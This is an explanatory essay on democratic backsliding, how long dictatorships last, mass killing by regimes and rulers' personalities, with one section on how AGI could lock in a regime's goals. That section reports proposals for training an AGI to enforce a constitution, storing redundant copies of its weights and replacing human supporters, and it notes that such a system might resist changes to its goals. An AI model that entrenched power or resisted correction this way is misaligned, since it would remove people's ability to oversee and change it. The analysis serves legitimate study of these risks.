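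Democracy declined faster in El Salvador, and the security forces played a larger part. President Nayib Bukele entered the legislature with armed soldiers in February 2020 to press it to approve a loan. His party won a large majority the next year, and on its first day the new assembly dismissed the top constitutional judges and the attorney general. The replacement judges let him stand again in 2024 despite a constitutional ban on immediate re-election, and in 2025 the assembly abolished presidential term limits. V-Dem's annual survey, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), compares the speed of El Salvador's decline between 2019 and 2021 to that of a military coup.

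Nord and colleagues identify 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025. Media censorship had worsened in 32 of them and repression of civil society in 30. Election authorities had become less independent in 25, and legislatures had become less able to investigate the government in 20. These counts don't show the order in which the changes happened, although Nord and colleagues say that freedom of expression is often the first to decline.

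### How often the slide stops

Once a democracy has begun to decline, it looks likely to break down. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Vanessa Boese and colleagues which found that only a fifth of such democracies avoid breakdown. In V-Dem's current figures, 28 of the 44 declining countries were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those 28 have already broken down.

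Neither figure is the chance that a leader who attempts a takeover will succeed. V-Dem records an episode only after small yearly declines add up to more than 0.1 on its 0-to-1 index of electoral democracy, so the data leave out attempts that opponents stop before that point. The 15 out of 28 also covers only declines that are still under way. It leaves out South Korea, whose decline ended after President Yoon Suk Yeol's attempt to impose martial law failed in December 2024, and Turkey, whose decline ended because the country had become a stable autocracy. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies had been on the list for at most two years, so some of them may still fail.

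Breakdowns do not always last. Marina Nord and other V-Dem researchers reported in 2025 that 52 per cent of autocratic slides since 1900 had soon turned into democratic recoveries, and that the share was 73 per cent over the last thirty years. Their count includes slides that began in autocracies and recoveries that came after a breakdown, so it is compatible with Boese's figure of one in five. The recovery rate matters at least as much as the breakdown rate to the risk of lasting dictatorship.

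Hungary's election of April 2026 came after eight years of electoral autocracy. When Nord and colleagues published their report in March, protests had increased and the opposition was organising to challenge Fidesz. An electoral autocrat can lose a vote, but a new government also has to undo the old one's changes. In Hungary, many of the relevant laws need a two-thirds majority to change, and Fidesz's appointees hold long terms. One election result therefore can't show by itself whether the takeover is reversible.

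Polish voters removed the Law and Justice party from government in 2023, and V-Dem counts the country as recovering, but presidential vetoes have delayed efforts to repair the courts. Zambia's democracy also recovered after a decline, but it then declined again, and V-Dem now classifies the country as an autocracy, though a borderline one.

### Where democracy stands, and who is counting

At the end of 2025, V-Dem counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. Because some cases are borderline, the number of democracies could be between 74 and 95. About 74 per cent of people live in autocracies. Only 18 countries are becoming more democratic.

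How bad the decline looks depends partly on whether countries are weighted by population. Democracy is back to its 1978 level for the average person and its 1995 level for the average country, which is 10 per cent below the 2012 peak. The gap is large because India, with nearly 1.5 billion people, counts as just one country in the second figure. V-Dem's steering committee, using the same data, emphasises that most countries were about as democratic in 2025 as in 2015.

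The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at measures that require little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found far less democratic decline over the past decade than expert ratings show. One possible explanation is that the experts have become harsher, which *Global Challenges to Democracy* describes as a problem of shifting standards among raters. Treisman is sympathetic to Little and Meng. In *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety*, he argues that global democracy is near its all-time high even by the expert ratings, and that public support for democracy has been rising in most liberal democracies.

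V-Dem researchers replied in 2024 that countable indicators miss important parts of democracy. Hungary, for example, held regular elections throughout Orbán's takeover. V-Dem also typically asks at least five experts to rate each indicator and publishes uncertainty ranges.

Using several experts reduces the effect of one person's mistakes, but it does not correct for a change of mood that they all share. Treisman's draft gives a reason to take this problem seriously, because V-Dem's polarisation measure rated the United States in 2020 as more polarised than Rwanda in 1994, the year of its genocide, or Germany in 1932. On the other hand, leaders who carry out takeovers try to preserve the appearance of democracy, so a measure based on visible events will tend to detect them late. Expert ratings seem more useful for finding individual takeovers than for judging small changes in the world average.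 The base rate should be treated as uncertain by at least the gap between Polity's 1.3 per cent and V-Dem's 2.3 per cent.

### What AI might change

Orbán needed many people to carry out his takeover, including legislators, judges, regulators and media owners. AI systems could do some of these supporters' work, as they could in a coup. The systems could monitor critical media, select opponents for tax audits and keep ministries working after a purge of officials. At present, a leader who dismisses thousands of experienced civil servants risks a visible collapse in public services and may lose votes as a result.

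Replacing staff with AI would help less with the legal steps. A constitutional judge matters because her rulings have legal force, and software that writes better rulings does not acquire that authority. Orbán and Bukele both captured the courts using legislative majorities they had won at elections. AI propaganda could help a leader win such a majority, but that is a different mechanism from replacing staff.

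AI might also change whom a leader depends on. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) suggests that China's AI sector could produce a new elite whose success depends on Xi Jinping, giving him an alternative to the established party elite. Kaire stresses that nobody knows how far this will go. An elected leader could try something similar by favouring AI companies that depend on him for contracts.

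Even without advanced AI, takeovers can move faster than courts and elections. The Hungarian judges lost their jobs before the European court ruled, and El Salvador's steep decline took about two years. A government that could draft and enforce measures much faster would leave courts and voters even less time to respond. 80,000 Hours also warns that very fast progress could make elections too infrequent to have much influence.

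AI could weaken the link between wealth and democratic stability on which Treisman's low estimates rest. He suggests that development protects democracy partly because educated, well-connected citizens can monitor leaders and resist them. If AI made countries much richer, his model would predict even safer democracies, but income from machines that need few workers might give citizens less leverage, as oil income is thought to. Treisman found that larger oil and gas revenues went with more democratic breakdowns in Freedom House's data, though not clearly in the other datasets. If AI income worked like oil income, past breakdown rates for rich democracies would understate the danger.

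AI could also make it harder for an elected government to become a dictatorship. 80,000 Hours notes that competition between AI companies could give the public access to capable systems, and that AI could make government more transparent. Journalists could use such systems to trace who owns a newspaper, and opposition parties could use them to work out what a long electoral bill would do before parliament votes on it. Courts could hear urgent cases in days instead of months. In Hungary, a faster ruling might have kept the judges in their posts if the government had been willing to obey it.

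## How long do dictatorships last, and what ends them?

The harm a dictatorship can do depends heavily on how long it lasts, and most have been fairly short-lived. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz identified 280 autocratic regimes that held power at some point between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years.

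A regime counts as ended here when a different group gains control of policy and of who can become leader, as when clerics replaced the Shah of Iran in 1979. Egypt's regime survived the assassination of Anwar Sadat in 1981 because Hosni Mubarak, another officer from Sadat's inner circle, took over and kept the same basic rules.

### Lifetimes by type

Some types of regime last much longer than others. The table compares some of them with an autocratic spell, which is an unbroken run of years under any kind of dictatorship. Forced endings include coups, uprisings, insurgencies and invasions.

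| Type | How long regimes lasted | How they ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military | Median 8 years; about 13% ended each year | More often by election or agreed rule change than by force |
| Personalist | Median 8 years | By force in more than 80% of cases |
| Party | Similar to a whole autocratic spell (median 23 years) | By force in more than 60% of cases |
| Monarchy | Similar to a whole autocratic spell; about 2% ended each year | Mostly by force |

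The eight-year median is for military and personalist regimes together. A military regime, with a 13 per cent chance of ending each year, has about a one-in-four chance of lasting a decade, while a monarchy, at 2 per cent, has about a four-in-five chance. The figure for monarchies comes from only 19 regimes, seven of which were still in power in 2010. Many weaker monarchies had fallen before 1946, so the figure mostly describes the sturdier ones.

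When a dictatorship fell, another dictatorship replaced it more than half the time. Democracy has become a more common result since the Cold War, but it still depends on how the old regime ends. Geddes and colleagues found that fewer than one in five forced endings led to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of the others. Their comparison did not control for other differences between the countries, so force may not be the cause. Personalist rulers have good reason to hold out until someone forces them from power, since 69 per cent of them faced exile, prison or death after losing office, compared with 37 per cent of rulers in party regimes.

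Because one dictatorship so often follows another, spells of dictatorship last much longer than single regimes. The median spell is 23 years by one common measure and 28 years by Polity's. Spells are the relevant measure of how long people will live without freedom, while the duration of regimes or individual rulers is more relevant to the risk that one ruler's aims will become permanent. Rivals or revolts removed individual rulers after about seven years on average.

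The public version of this dataset was last updated in June 2014, according to QoG's *Autocratic Regime Data*, a University of Gothenburg catalogue entry. Frantz later extended the records to 2019 for her work with Andrea Kendall-Taylor, a former US intelligence officer.

### Regimes that have not ended yet

In 2010, 54 of the 280 regimes were still in power. Averaging the lifetimes of the other 226 would leave out some of the most durable dictatorships. Counting the 54 as having ended in 2010 would still make the average too low, because many of them lasted years longer.

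The 280 regimes ruled for 4,587 years in total during the period, which is 16.4 years each. Dividing the same total by the 226 endings gives about 20 years, a better estimate of how long a regime lasts from start to finish if the hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate is the same calculation turned upside down:

226 / 4,587 ≈ 4.9 per cent a year

The bias is far larger for the five totalitarian regimes considered earlier. The three that have ended (Nazi Germany, the Khmer Rouge and the Soviet regime) lasted 30 years on average, but including the years that communist China and North Korea have lasted so far raises the estimated lifetime to 82 years.

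Published figures for how long the Soviet regime lasted vary. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, give 69 years, which matches the life of the Soviet Union as a state, from December 1922 to December 1991. The whole period of Communist rule was 74 years. 80,000 Hours gives 79, which is wrong on either definition.

Statisticians often use the Kaplan–Meier estimator to avoid assuming that the hazard rate is constant. At each age t at which a regime ended, let n be the number of regimes that had reached that age and d the number that ended then. The share that survives past age t is the product of all the terms up to that age:

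S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

For the five totalitarian regimes, the estimated share surviving falls to 4/5 after the length of the Khmer Rouge's rule, 3/5 after Nazi Germany's and 2/5 after the Soviet Union's. It stays at 2/5 up to 78 years, North Korea's age in 2026. There is no estimate beyond that because none of the regimes has lasted longer.

Of the five regimes, only the Soviet one began early enough to have reached its hundredth year by 2026, and North Korea's is still in power. This seriously weakens the claim that such regimes cannot last much beyond seventy or eighty years.

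At a hazard rate of 4.9 per cent a year, only about 2 per cent of regimes would survive for 74 years, so the Soviet Union, China and North Korea probably had much lower rates than most dictatorships. In *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (2020), Jean Lachapelle, Steven Levitsky, Lucan Way and colleagues studied autocracies since 1900 and found that those born in violent social revolutions were especially durable. They argue that this is because early military threats pushed these regimes to build united parties and loyal security forces, and the revolutions destroyed rival centres of power. If they are right, an AI system that gave an ordinary dictator a loyal security force might bring his regime's hazard rate closer to that of a revolutionary regime.

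### Internal resistance

80,000 Hours attributes the fall of totalitarian regimes to a mix of internal resistance, external competition and the succession problem, which its piece *Why Orwell would hate AI* defines as the possibility of social and political change after a dictator's death. 80,000 Hours argues that AI could help a ruler overcome all three, so it matters how much each has contributed to the fall of past regimes.

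Most successful resistance has come from people close to the ruler. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 autocrats who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, and popular uprisings removed 32. Another 30 left under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

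These are counts of rulers, not regimes, which often survive a change of leader. Geddes and colleagues found that only about 45 per cent of leadership changes in autocracies brought down the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy.

Svolik also found that insiders become less likely to remove a ruler the longer he stays in office. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz see the same pattern among non-monarchical autocrats who were in power after the Cold War and had ruled for at least twenty years. About 31 per cent of them died in office, revolts ousted 24 per cent, and coups removed only 10 per cent. The pattern arises partly because the rulers who were easiest to overthrow never reached twenty years. Rulers who last that long have often had time to get rid of rivals, and their officials have settled into a shared understanding of how the system works.

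Protest is therefore a bigger part of the danger for entrenched rulers than Svolik's total suggests, but it has been failing more often. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth reports that about 65 per cent of non-violent revolutionary campaigns succeeded in the 1990s, compared with fewer than 34 per cent since 2010. Only about 8 per cent of armed campaigns have succeeded since 2010. Non-violent campaigns have also become smaller relative to the population, and Chenoweth thinks they rely too much on street demonstrations and too little on strikes and other forms of non-cooperation. Better surveillance may have contributed to the decline, but it isn't the only plausible cause.

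Even when crowds bring down a ruler, insiders usually play a part. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz point out that security chiefs often decide the outcome by refusing to protect him or by removing him. AI-controlled police and soldiers could take that decision away from them, which would weaken both coups and uprisings. But someone would still have to maintain the AI systems and have the authority to change their instructions. Those people would be insiders too, and insiders removed the ruler in two-thirds of Svolik's cases.

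### Defeat from outside

80,000 Hours lists Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy, the Empire of Japan and the Khmer Rouge as regimes that fell to military defeat. The Allies conquered Germany and forced Japan to surrender in 1945. Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge out of Cambodia's capital in January 1979.

Italy is less straightforward because military defeat created the crisis, but insiders removed Mussolini. After the Allies landed in Sicily in July 1943, his own Grand Council voted against him and the king ordered his arrest.

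Germany, Italy and Japan also lost the same war as allies, so they are not three independent tests of what happens to aggressive dictatorships. Foreign conquest has rarely ended a dictatorship since then. Geddes and colleagues identify three regimes that foreign occupation brought down between 1946 and 2010, in the Dominican Republic in 1965, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003. The United States led all three interventions. These cases make up just over 1 per cent of the dictatorships that ended in that period, although the count excludes cases where foreign troops joined domestic opponents of a regime.

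The strongest dictatorships already face little danger of conquest. No country has conquered a nuclear-armed state, and North Korea has both nuclear weapons and a treaty with China. AI therefore wouldn't have to do much to protect such a regime from invasion.

Foreign rivals can still wear down a regime without fighting it. The Soviet Union's leaders spent heavily to keep up with the American military while their economy fell further behind, and that strain helped persuade Gorbachev to attempt reform. To escape this pressure, a regime would need an economy that kept pace with its rivals' or enough power to dominate them. 80,000 Hours argues that a large lead in AI could make that dominance possible. It also considers a more modest scenario in which one large country uses AI to entrench its rulers at home. Foreign pressure would remain in that case.

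### When the ruler dies

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, looked at all 79 autocrats who died in office of natural causes between 1946 and 2012. They found that these deaths usually neither opened the way to reform nor started a struggle for power, though many observers expect one or the other.

Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, which they wrote to summarise the article, gives the main results:

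| How the leader left | Regime intact the next year | Regime intact after five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural death in office | 87% | 76% |
| Other exits | 43% | 32% |

A coup occurred in the same year as only 6 per cent of leaders' deaths, compared with 32 per cent of other exits from power. When a leader's death did lead to the end of the regime, a new autocracy followed 70 per cent of the time. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain this stability by the interests of the surviving elite, who chose to support the old leader and could lose their privileges if they fight over the succession.

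Comparing leaders' deaths with other exits exaggerates the difference, because a revolution that removes a ruler often ends his regime at the same moment. A comparison with ordinary years is more useful. At the average annual risk of ending, 4.9 per cent, about 95 per cent of regimes would survive one year and 78 per cent would survive five. Regimes whose leaders died did somewhat worse than this in the first year and about as well over five. After the first year, their annual risk fell to around 3 per cent.

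Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because leaders who die in office tend to run stable regimes. They had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for those who left in other ways. Had they lived, their regimes might have survived at a higher rate than the average. The first year after a leader's death therefore looks risky, but far less so than people usually assume. Personalised dictatorships, which lack a strong party or military, are the most vulnerable. Of these, 22 per cent collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6 per cent of institutionalised ones.

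Succession was more dangerous in earlier centuries. In *Leader Succession and Civil War* (2020), Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell studied 28 European states over eight hundred years. They looked at monarchs who died naturally to separate the effects of succession from those of an existing crisis, since unrest doesn't usually cause a king to die of illness. They found that succession substantially increased the risk of civil war, but hereditary rules reduced it. As these rules replaced the election of monarchs, wars of succession became much rarer.

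In *Delivering Stability* (2014), Kokkonen and Sundell explain why primogeniture, where the eldest son inherits, worked so well. If a ruler names no heir, his supporters have reason to worry about what will happen to them after he dies. But a powerful adult heir may seize power rather than wait for the ruler to die. A young son can usually wait, and because he is next in line, the elite know whom to support when the time comes.

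Modern dictators face the same problem. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz describe how Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan handed the presidency to a chosen successor in 2019 but kept real power as chairman of the Security Council. In January 2022, the successor used mass protests to push him out. In Zimbabwe, the military removed Robert Mugabe because he seemed to be preparing his wife to take over.

Some republics have adopted hereditary succession, as monarchies do. Power in North Korea has passed from father to son twice. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad succeeded his father as president in 2000, and the regime lasted until rebels took Damascus in December 2024. Dictatorships can therefore often survive a ruler's death without any new technology.

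Dictatorships have been much less successful at preserving a leader's aims than at surviving his departure, as the changes after Stalin and Mao show. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz record whether the same group and rules remained, not whether the new leader pursued the same goals.

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, after Konstantin Chernenko died in office, and the Communist Party kept power for another six years. The regime therefore counts as surviving Chernenko's death under a five-year test, even though Gorbachev's reforms helped bring it down. The claim that regimes collapse when rulers die is mostly wrong, but there is more support for the claim that successors eventually change what the regime does.

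### Keeping a regime's goals fixed

*AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, addresses this second problem. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people do, would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of goals almost perfectly and to build institutions that competently pursue those goals for millions or even trillions of years.

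A written constitution cannot do this by itself, because people have to interpret it. The founders die, new situations arise, and later judges read the same words differently. An AI system trained to understand the founders' intentions could preserve much more than the words, because later generations could ask a stored copy how to handle a case nobody had foreseen.

Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a later version of the argument, describes the procedure roughly as follows:

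1. Train an AGI to understand a constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give the AGI enough power to enforce it.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, in several places.
4. Reload the original from time to time to check the systems that are doing the enforcing.

Copying protects the stored goals through error correction. Suppose three sites each hold a copy of one binary digit, and each copy has an independent chance p of becoming corrupted before the next check. At each check, the system restores whichever value the majority of copies hold. It fails only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of:

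3p² − 2p³

If p is 1 per cent, the chance of failure is about 0.03 per cent, or about 0.001 per cent with five copies. More copies and more frequent checks can make accidental corruption extremely unlikely, even over very long periods. But this holds only if the copies fail independently. One order to alter every site, or one flaw in the software that compares the copies, could make them all fail at once.

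The system enforcing the regime's goals would not age or need an heir, which would deal with succession fairly directly. Finnveden and his co-authors argue that the regime could withstand internal resistance by replacing human supporters with AI systems, and Davidson and colleagues make a similar argument about coups.

The report's answer to external threats is more conditional. It considers an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to establish and equip to defend itself, and makes a strong case that such an institution could last. A single dictator would first have to reach a comparable position, and the report doesn't show that this is likely.

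Societies also change for reasons other than these three forces. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky described lock-in as a weak point in his own argument about the importance of AI this century. He noted that governments have had only limited ability to monitor and control their societies, and that natural events such as changes in climate can disrupt any society. He expects rapid technological progress to weaken these sources of change. For example, a past dynasty could lose power after a few failed harvests, whereas an AI-run state might predict floods or move its data centres.

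### What could still break the lock

A ruler might want an AI system to keep order and honour his wishes, but training could give it subtly different goals. Error correction would then preserve those goals just as well as the ones he intended. Human successors can abandon a disastrous policy, as Deng Xiaoping abandoned much of Mao's, but a system designed to prevent changes in its goals might not. The risk of such a training error makes a dictator less likely to get the future he wanted, but the result could still be permanent.

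The system also has to keep learning without its goals changing. If it never updated, it would become easier to outwit as the world changed, but if it learned freely, it might come to interpret its instructions differently. Reloading the original to check its successors helps only if it can understand what they are doing, and after a century of progress it might struggle to judge whether a far more capable system was still following the constitution. Having each version regularly check the next would narrow that gap, but small mistakes might then add up.

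Error correction protects a regime's information, but it doesn't give the regime an army or an economy. Even a regime that preserved its goals perfectly might lose a war to a rival with comparable AI. 80,000 Hours also points out that new technology could help people share information and support resistance movements. Lock-in therefore also requires a lasting lead over everyone else, and much of the disagreement about lock-in is over whether anyone could obtain that lead.

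Even a regime without rivals would have to deal with changing circumstances. Finnveden and his co-authors can reply that a regime can change its methods while keeping its goals fixed, and that seems right for a simple goal such as keeping one group in power. The reply is less convincing for goals that depend on a particular society. For example, a constitution that gave authority to a party's central committee would need interpretation if most of the party's members were digital minds, or if much of the population lived on other planets. A stored copy could always give an answer, but there might be no fact about what the founders would have wanted.

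The handover to an AI system may be the hardest step for a dictator. 80,000 Hours imagines a ruler directing an AI system to pursue his goals after his death, with control of the state's military and surveillance. If he gives the system that control while he is alive, he may be unable to take it back, which is an extreme form of the old problem of the powerful heir. If he waits, his ministers and generals have to carry out the transfer after he dies. In the past, such officials have usually kept the regime going because it protected their own positions, so they would have a strong reason to switch off a system meant to replace them.

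## How much harm has unchecked power done, and who ends up holding it?

A dictatorship can do great harm quickly. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodians in four years, according to 80,000 Hours. The most widely quoted total for the twentieth century comes from the political scientist R. J. Rummel, who estimated in *20th Century Democide* that governments killed almost 170 million people between 1900 and 1987, more than four times the number who died in battle. He thought the true figure could be as high as 360 million.

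Rummel used the term "democide" for any intentional killing of unarmed people by a government's agents, including genocide, massacres, and deaths from forced labour or from famines that a government deliberately caused or ignored. It excludes soldiers killed in combat and civilians killed in attacks on mainly military targets.

### Where the totals come from

Rummel gathered more than 8,100 estimates from over a thousand sources, covering 219 regimes and armed groups. He worked out low, middle and high figures and added up the middle ones, expecting exaggerations and underestimates to largely cancel out. That works only if the sources err in both directions. If every estimate is too high, the total will be too high however many he gathered. Barbara Harff, a genocide scholar who admired much of Rummel's work, objected that the numbers he chose almost always leaned towards the highest guesses.

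The Soviet figures show how large the error can be. Rummel thought almost 40 million people had probably died in the Soviet labour camps over some seventy years. Soviet archives record roughly 1.7 million deaths in the camps and labour colonies between 1930 and 1953. The records are incomplete, partly because officials released prisoners who were about to die, but few historians now believe the camps killed tens of millions. *The 20th century’s Bloodiest “Megamurderers” according to Prof. R.J. Rummel* (2018) reproduces Rummel's list of the worst individual leaders, which attributes over 42 million deaths in all to Stalin. The historian Timothy Snyder puts the total at about 9 million, even when he includes foreseeable deaths from hunger and deportation.

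The largest dispute about China is over intent. In the Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, Mao's government forced peasants into communes and took their grain on the basis of harvest figures that local officials had inflated. Estimates of deaths in the famine that followed range from about 15 million to 45 million, and many demographers put the number near 30 million. Rummel at first counted none of these deaths as democide. In 2005 he decided that Mao had knowingly let people starve, and added 38 million. He also added 50 million deaths under colonial rule. The two changes raised his total for the century from 174 million to 262 million.

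The colonial deaths also complicate his main thesis, that "Power kills, absolute Power kills absolutely," because several colonial powers were democracies at home. The deaths weaken the thesis if they are counted as killings by democracies, but they fit it well if what matters is whether the victims had any say in how they were governed.

In Cambodia, the uncertainty is mostly about how many people died. Harff first used estimates of 1.9 to 3 million deaths in a population of about 7 million, but lowered them after seeing a CIA demographic study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million. Together, these estimates range from 17 to 43 per cent of the population. Rummel's figure is over 31 per cent.

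Even the low estimates add up to about 31 million deaths: 9 million under Stalin, 15 million in the Great Leap Forward, 1.2 million in Cambodia and the 5.5 million people Harff counts as victims of Nazi genocide in the narrow sense.

### Most dictatorships never kill on this scale

A few regimes account for most of the deaths. Rummel attributes over 151 million deaths, about 89 per cent of his total, to 15 regimes that each killed at least a million people. These were 7 per cent of the regimes and groups he studied. Nazi Germany and the communist regimes of the Soviet Union, China, Cambodia, Vietnam and Yugoslavia account for nearly 128 million. Rummel's high Soviet figures somewhat exaggerate this concentration, but the deaths would still be very concentrated under lower estimates.

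Many harsh dictatorships kill far fewer people. Harff points to Saudi Arabia, one of the world's most authoritarian states, where executions number only in the hundreds. Elected governments sometimes kill more. In 1989 and 1990, Sri Lanka's government authorised military squads to hunt down members and suspected supporters of a rebel movement, and between 13,000 and 30,000 people died.

In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), Harff examined 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997 and found that 35 led to genocide or politicide, her word for killing people because of their political or social affiliations. With roughly 130 states existing at a time, 35 cases in 43 years is about 0.6 per cent per country per year.

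The rate must be higher for autocracies, but we can estimate a rough upper limit. If all 35 cases had begun in autocracies, and autocracies made up about two-thirds of the world's states in those years, their rate would be about 0.9 per cent a year. That is a 12 per cent chance over 14 years, the median life of a dictatorship, so most dictatorships end without a genocide or politicide. The danger is concentrated in periods of upheaval, since 28 per cent of the crises Harff studied led to one. Within such crises, she found autocracies about three and a half times as likely as democracies to turn to mass killing.

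Because harm varies so much between regimes, the average death toll is a poor guide to what any one regime will do, and it is also hard to estimate. Suppose one regime in a hundred kills 20 million people and each of the others kills 10,000. The true average is about 210,000. Someone who studies 50 regimes has about a 60 per cent chance of finding none that killed 20 million, and will then estimate the average at 10,000. If the sample includes one such regime, the estimate will be about 410,000.

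The rare cases also matter most when we estimate what a new technology might do. In this example, a technology that doubled the number of people killed by every ordinary dictator would add about 10,000 deaths to the average. One that raised the chance of a giant killer from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent would add about 20,000.

### Famine and democracy

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Elections and a critical press give a government strong reasons to prevent mass starvation, and a free press also helps it learn early that people are going hungry. Mao's government had neither. Local officials reported record harvests, and when the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in 1959, Mao dismissed him.

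Whether there are exceptions depends on what counts as a functioning democracy. Sudan had an elected government in 1988, when famine killed perhaps 250,000 people in the south. The government was fighting a civil war there and obstructed relief, and the war had kept many southerners from voting. Malawi was also a democracy in 2002, when at least several hundred people starved after the government had sold its grain reserve. Sen's defenders can say that neither democracy was functioning properly, but his claim becomes true by definition if any famine is enough to prove that. The weaker claim that famines are much rarer and smaller in democracies holds up well.

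Sen did not think democracy prevents every kind of hunger. He and Jean Drèze calculated in 1989 that India's ordinary death rate was enough higher than China's to lead to more extra deaths every eight years or so than China's famine had. Indian voters and newspapers were good at making the government respond to sudden disasters, but much worse at making it deal with chronic poverty.

### Does it matter who the ruler is?

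A few regimes did most of the killing, perhaps because their rulers were unusually dangerous people. But those rulers may instead have been fairly ordinary politicians who held power when war and revolution made mass killing likely. Mass killings are too rare to test these explanations directly, but economists have found a way to test whether leaders affect economic growth.

*Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) examines leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. As in the study of European monarchs, such deaths help separate the effect of a new ruler from that of an existing crisis. The paper identifies 57 suitable deaths among 1,108 leaders in 130 countries and compares economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

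Growth fluctuates anyway, so they checked whether the changes were larger than each country's usual fluctuations. Their measure, J, is the average squared change in growth divided by what those fluctuations alone would produce. In their model, it works out as:

J = 1 + Tθ²(1 − ρ) / σ²

T is the number of years on each side of the death, and σ is the usual size of yearly fluctuations in growth. ρ is the correlation between the quality of one leader and the next. θ is the extra growth from a leader one standard deviation better than average. If leaders make no difference, θ is zero and J is 1.

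"Do Leaders Matter?" (Jones and Olken, 2005) compares countries' economic growth before and after a leader died in office of natural causes or in an accident. The variance of the change in growth was 1.31 times what would be expected if leaders had no effect, and 1.62 times for autocrats. If annual growth has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points and the quality of successive leaders is uncorrelated, a leader one standard deviation better adds about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, or 2.1 points among autocrats. An extra 2.1 points a year would make a country 23 per cent richer after a decade. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect on growth. Among autocrats, the effect was strongest where there were no political parties or legislature to constrain them.

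In China, one of the clearest examples, the economy grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent a year afterwards. But across countries, growth rose by only 0.4 percentage points on average after an autocrat died, because declines in some countries offset large improvements in others. Unchecked power seems to widen the range of results, both good and bad.

The contrast with democracies may arise partly because a deputy from the same party often succeeds an elected leader who dies. If successive leaders are very alike, ρ is close to 1 and J stays near 1 even if leaders matter a great deal.

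Showing that leaders matter is also much easier than identifying which ones do. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that few were statistically significant. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in wars after leaders' deaths, although wars may be too rare for 57 deaths to reveal a change. Extending their finding that leaders matter to mass killing is therefore a guess, though it seems reasonable for the Great Leap Forward, which Mao championed and defended against critics in his own party.

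### The personalities of dictators

Althaus and Baumann argue that rulers with malevolent personalities were involved in some of the worst catastrophes in history. They focus on four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism, or manipulating others for one's own ends
- narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance
- psychopathy, which includes callousness and a lack of guilt
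- sadism, or taking pleasure in other people's suffering

According to biographies, Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture and Mao enjoyed watching it. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, claimed that Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the 1944 assassination plotters being hanged. Speer spent decades trying to distance himself from Hitler, so he was not a neutral witness. Much of the evidence about dictators' private behaviour comes from people with similar reasons to exaggerate or conceal.

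Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that political instability or extremist ideology might explain the atrocities better, but add that these explanations overlap, because people with dark traits are more drawn to extremism. They also warn that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in rulers who did great harm and overlook them in rulers who did good.

Their own examples show how hard such judgements are. They name Mustafa Kemal Atatürk among several autocrats who seemed more benevolent and enacted relatively beneficial policies, but Rummel lists Atatürk's Turkey of 1919 to 1923 among the five deadliest regimes that killed fewer than a million people.

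Expert ratings are more systematic. In *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (2020), Nai and Toros compared 157 candidates from 81 elections between 2016 and 2019. They classed 14 as having autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin, Viktor Orbán, Rodrigo Duterte and Donald Trump. On average, about six scholars rated each candidate's personality on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Trait | 14 strongmen | All other candidates | Other right-wing candidates |
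| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 | 2.99 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 | 2.45 |
| Emotional stability | 1.60 | 2.26 | 2.05 |

The gap in psychopathy falls from 0.90 to 0.50 when the strongmen are compared with other right-wing candidates. This matters because all 14 strongmen are on the right and the experts leaned somewhat to the left. The experts also answered only two questions about each trait.

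A more serious problem is that the experts knew how these leaders had behaved. Duterte has openly defended extrajudicial killings, so we would expect experts to rate him as callous. The scores may therefore partly reflect the same behaviour that led Nai and Toros to class these leaders as strongmen, and do little to explain it.

Nai and Toros studied only candidates in competitive elections, which excludes the rulers of closed dictatorships such as North Korea and China. We can therefore learn little from their results about people who take power by force or rise through a ruling party. High scores are also common among politicians who are not strongmen. Emmanuel Macron, for example, scored above 3.5 for narcissism.

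Screening would have to work before a person gained power, when there is much less behaviour to judge. Althaus and Baumann think the most dangerous people would be disciplined and charming enough to avoid detection, and could easily lie on a personality questionnaire. They therefore recommend developing tests that are hard to manipulate, perhaps using ratings from former colleagues.

### Selection and corruption

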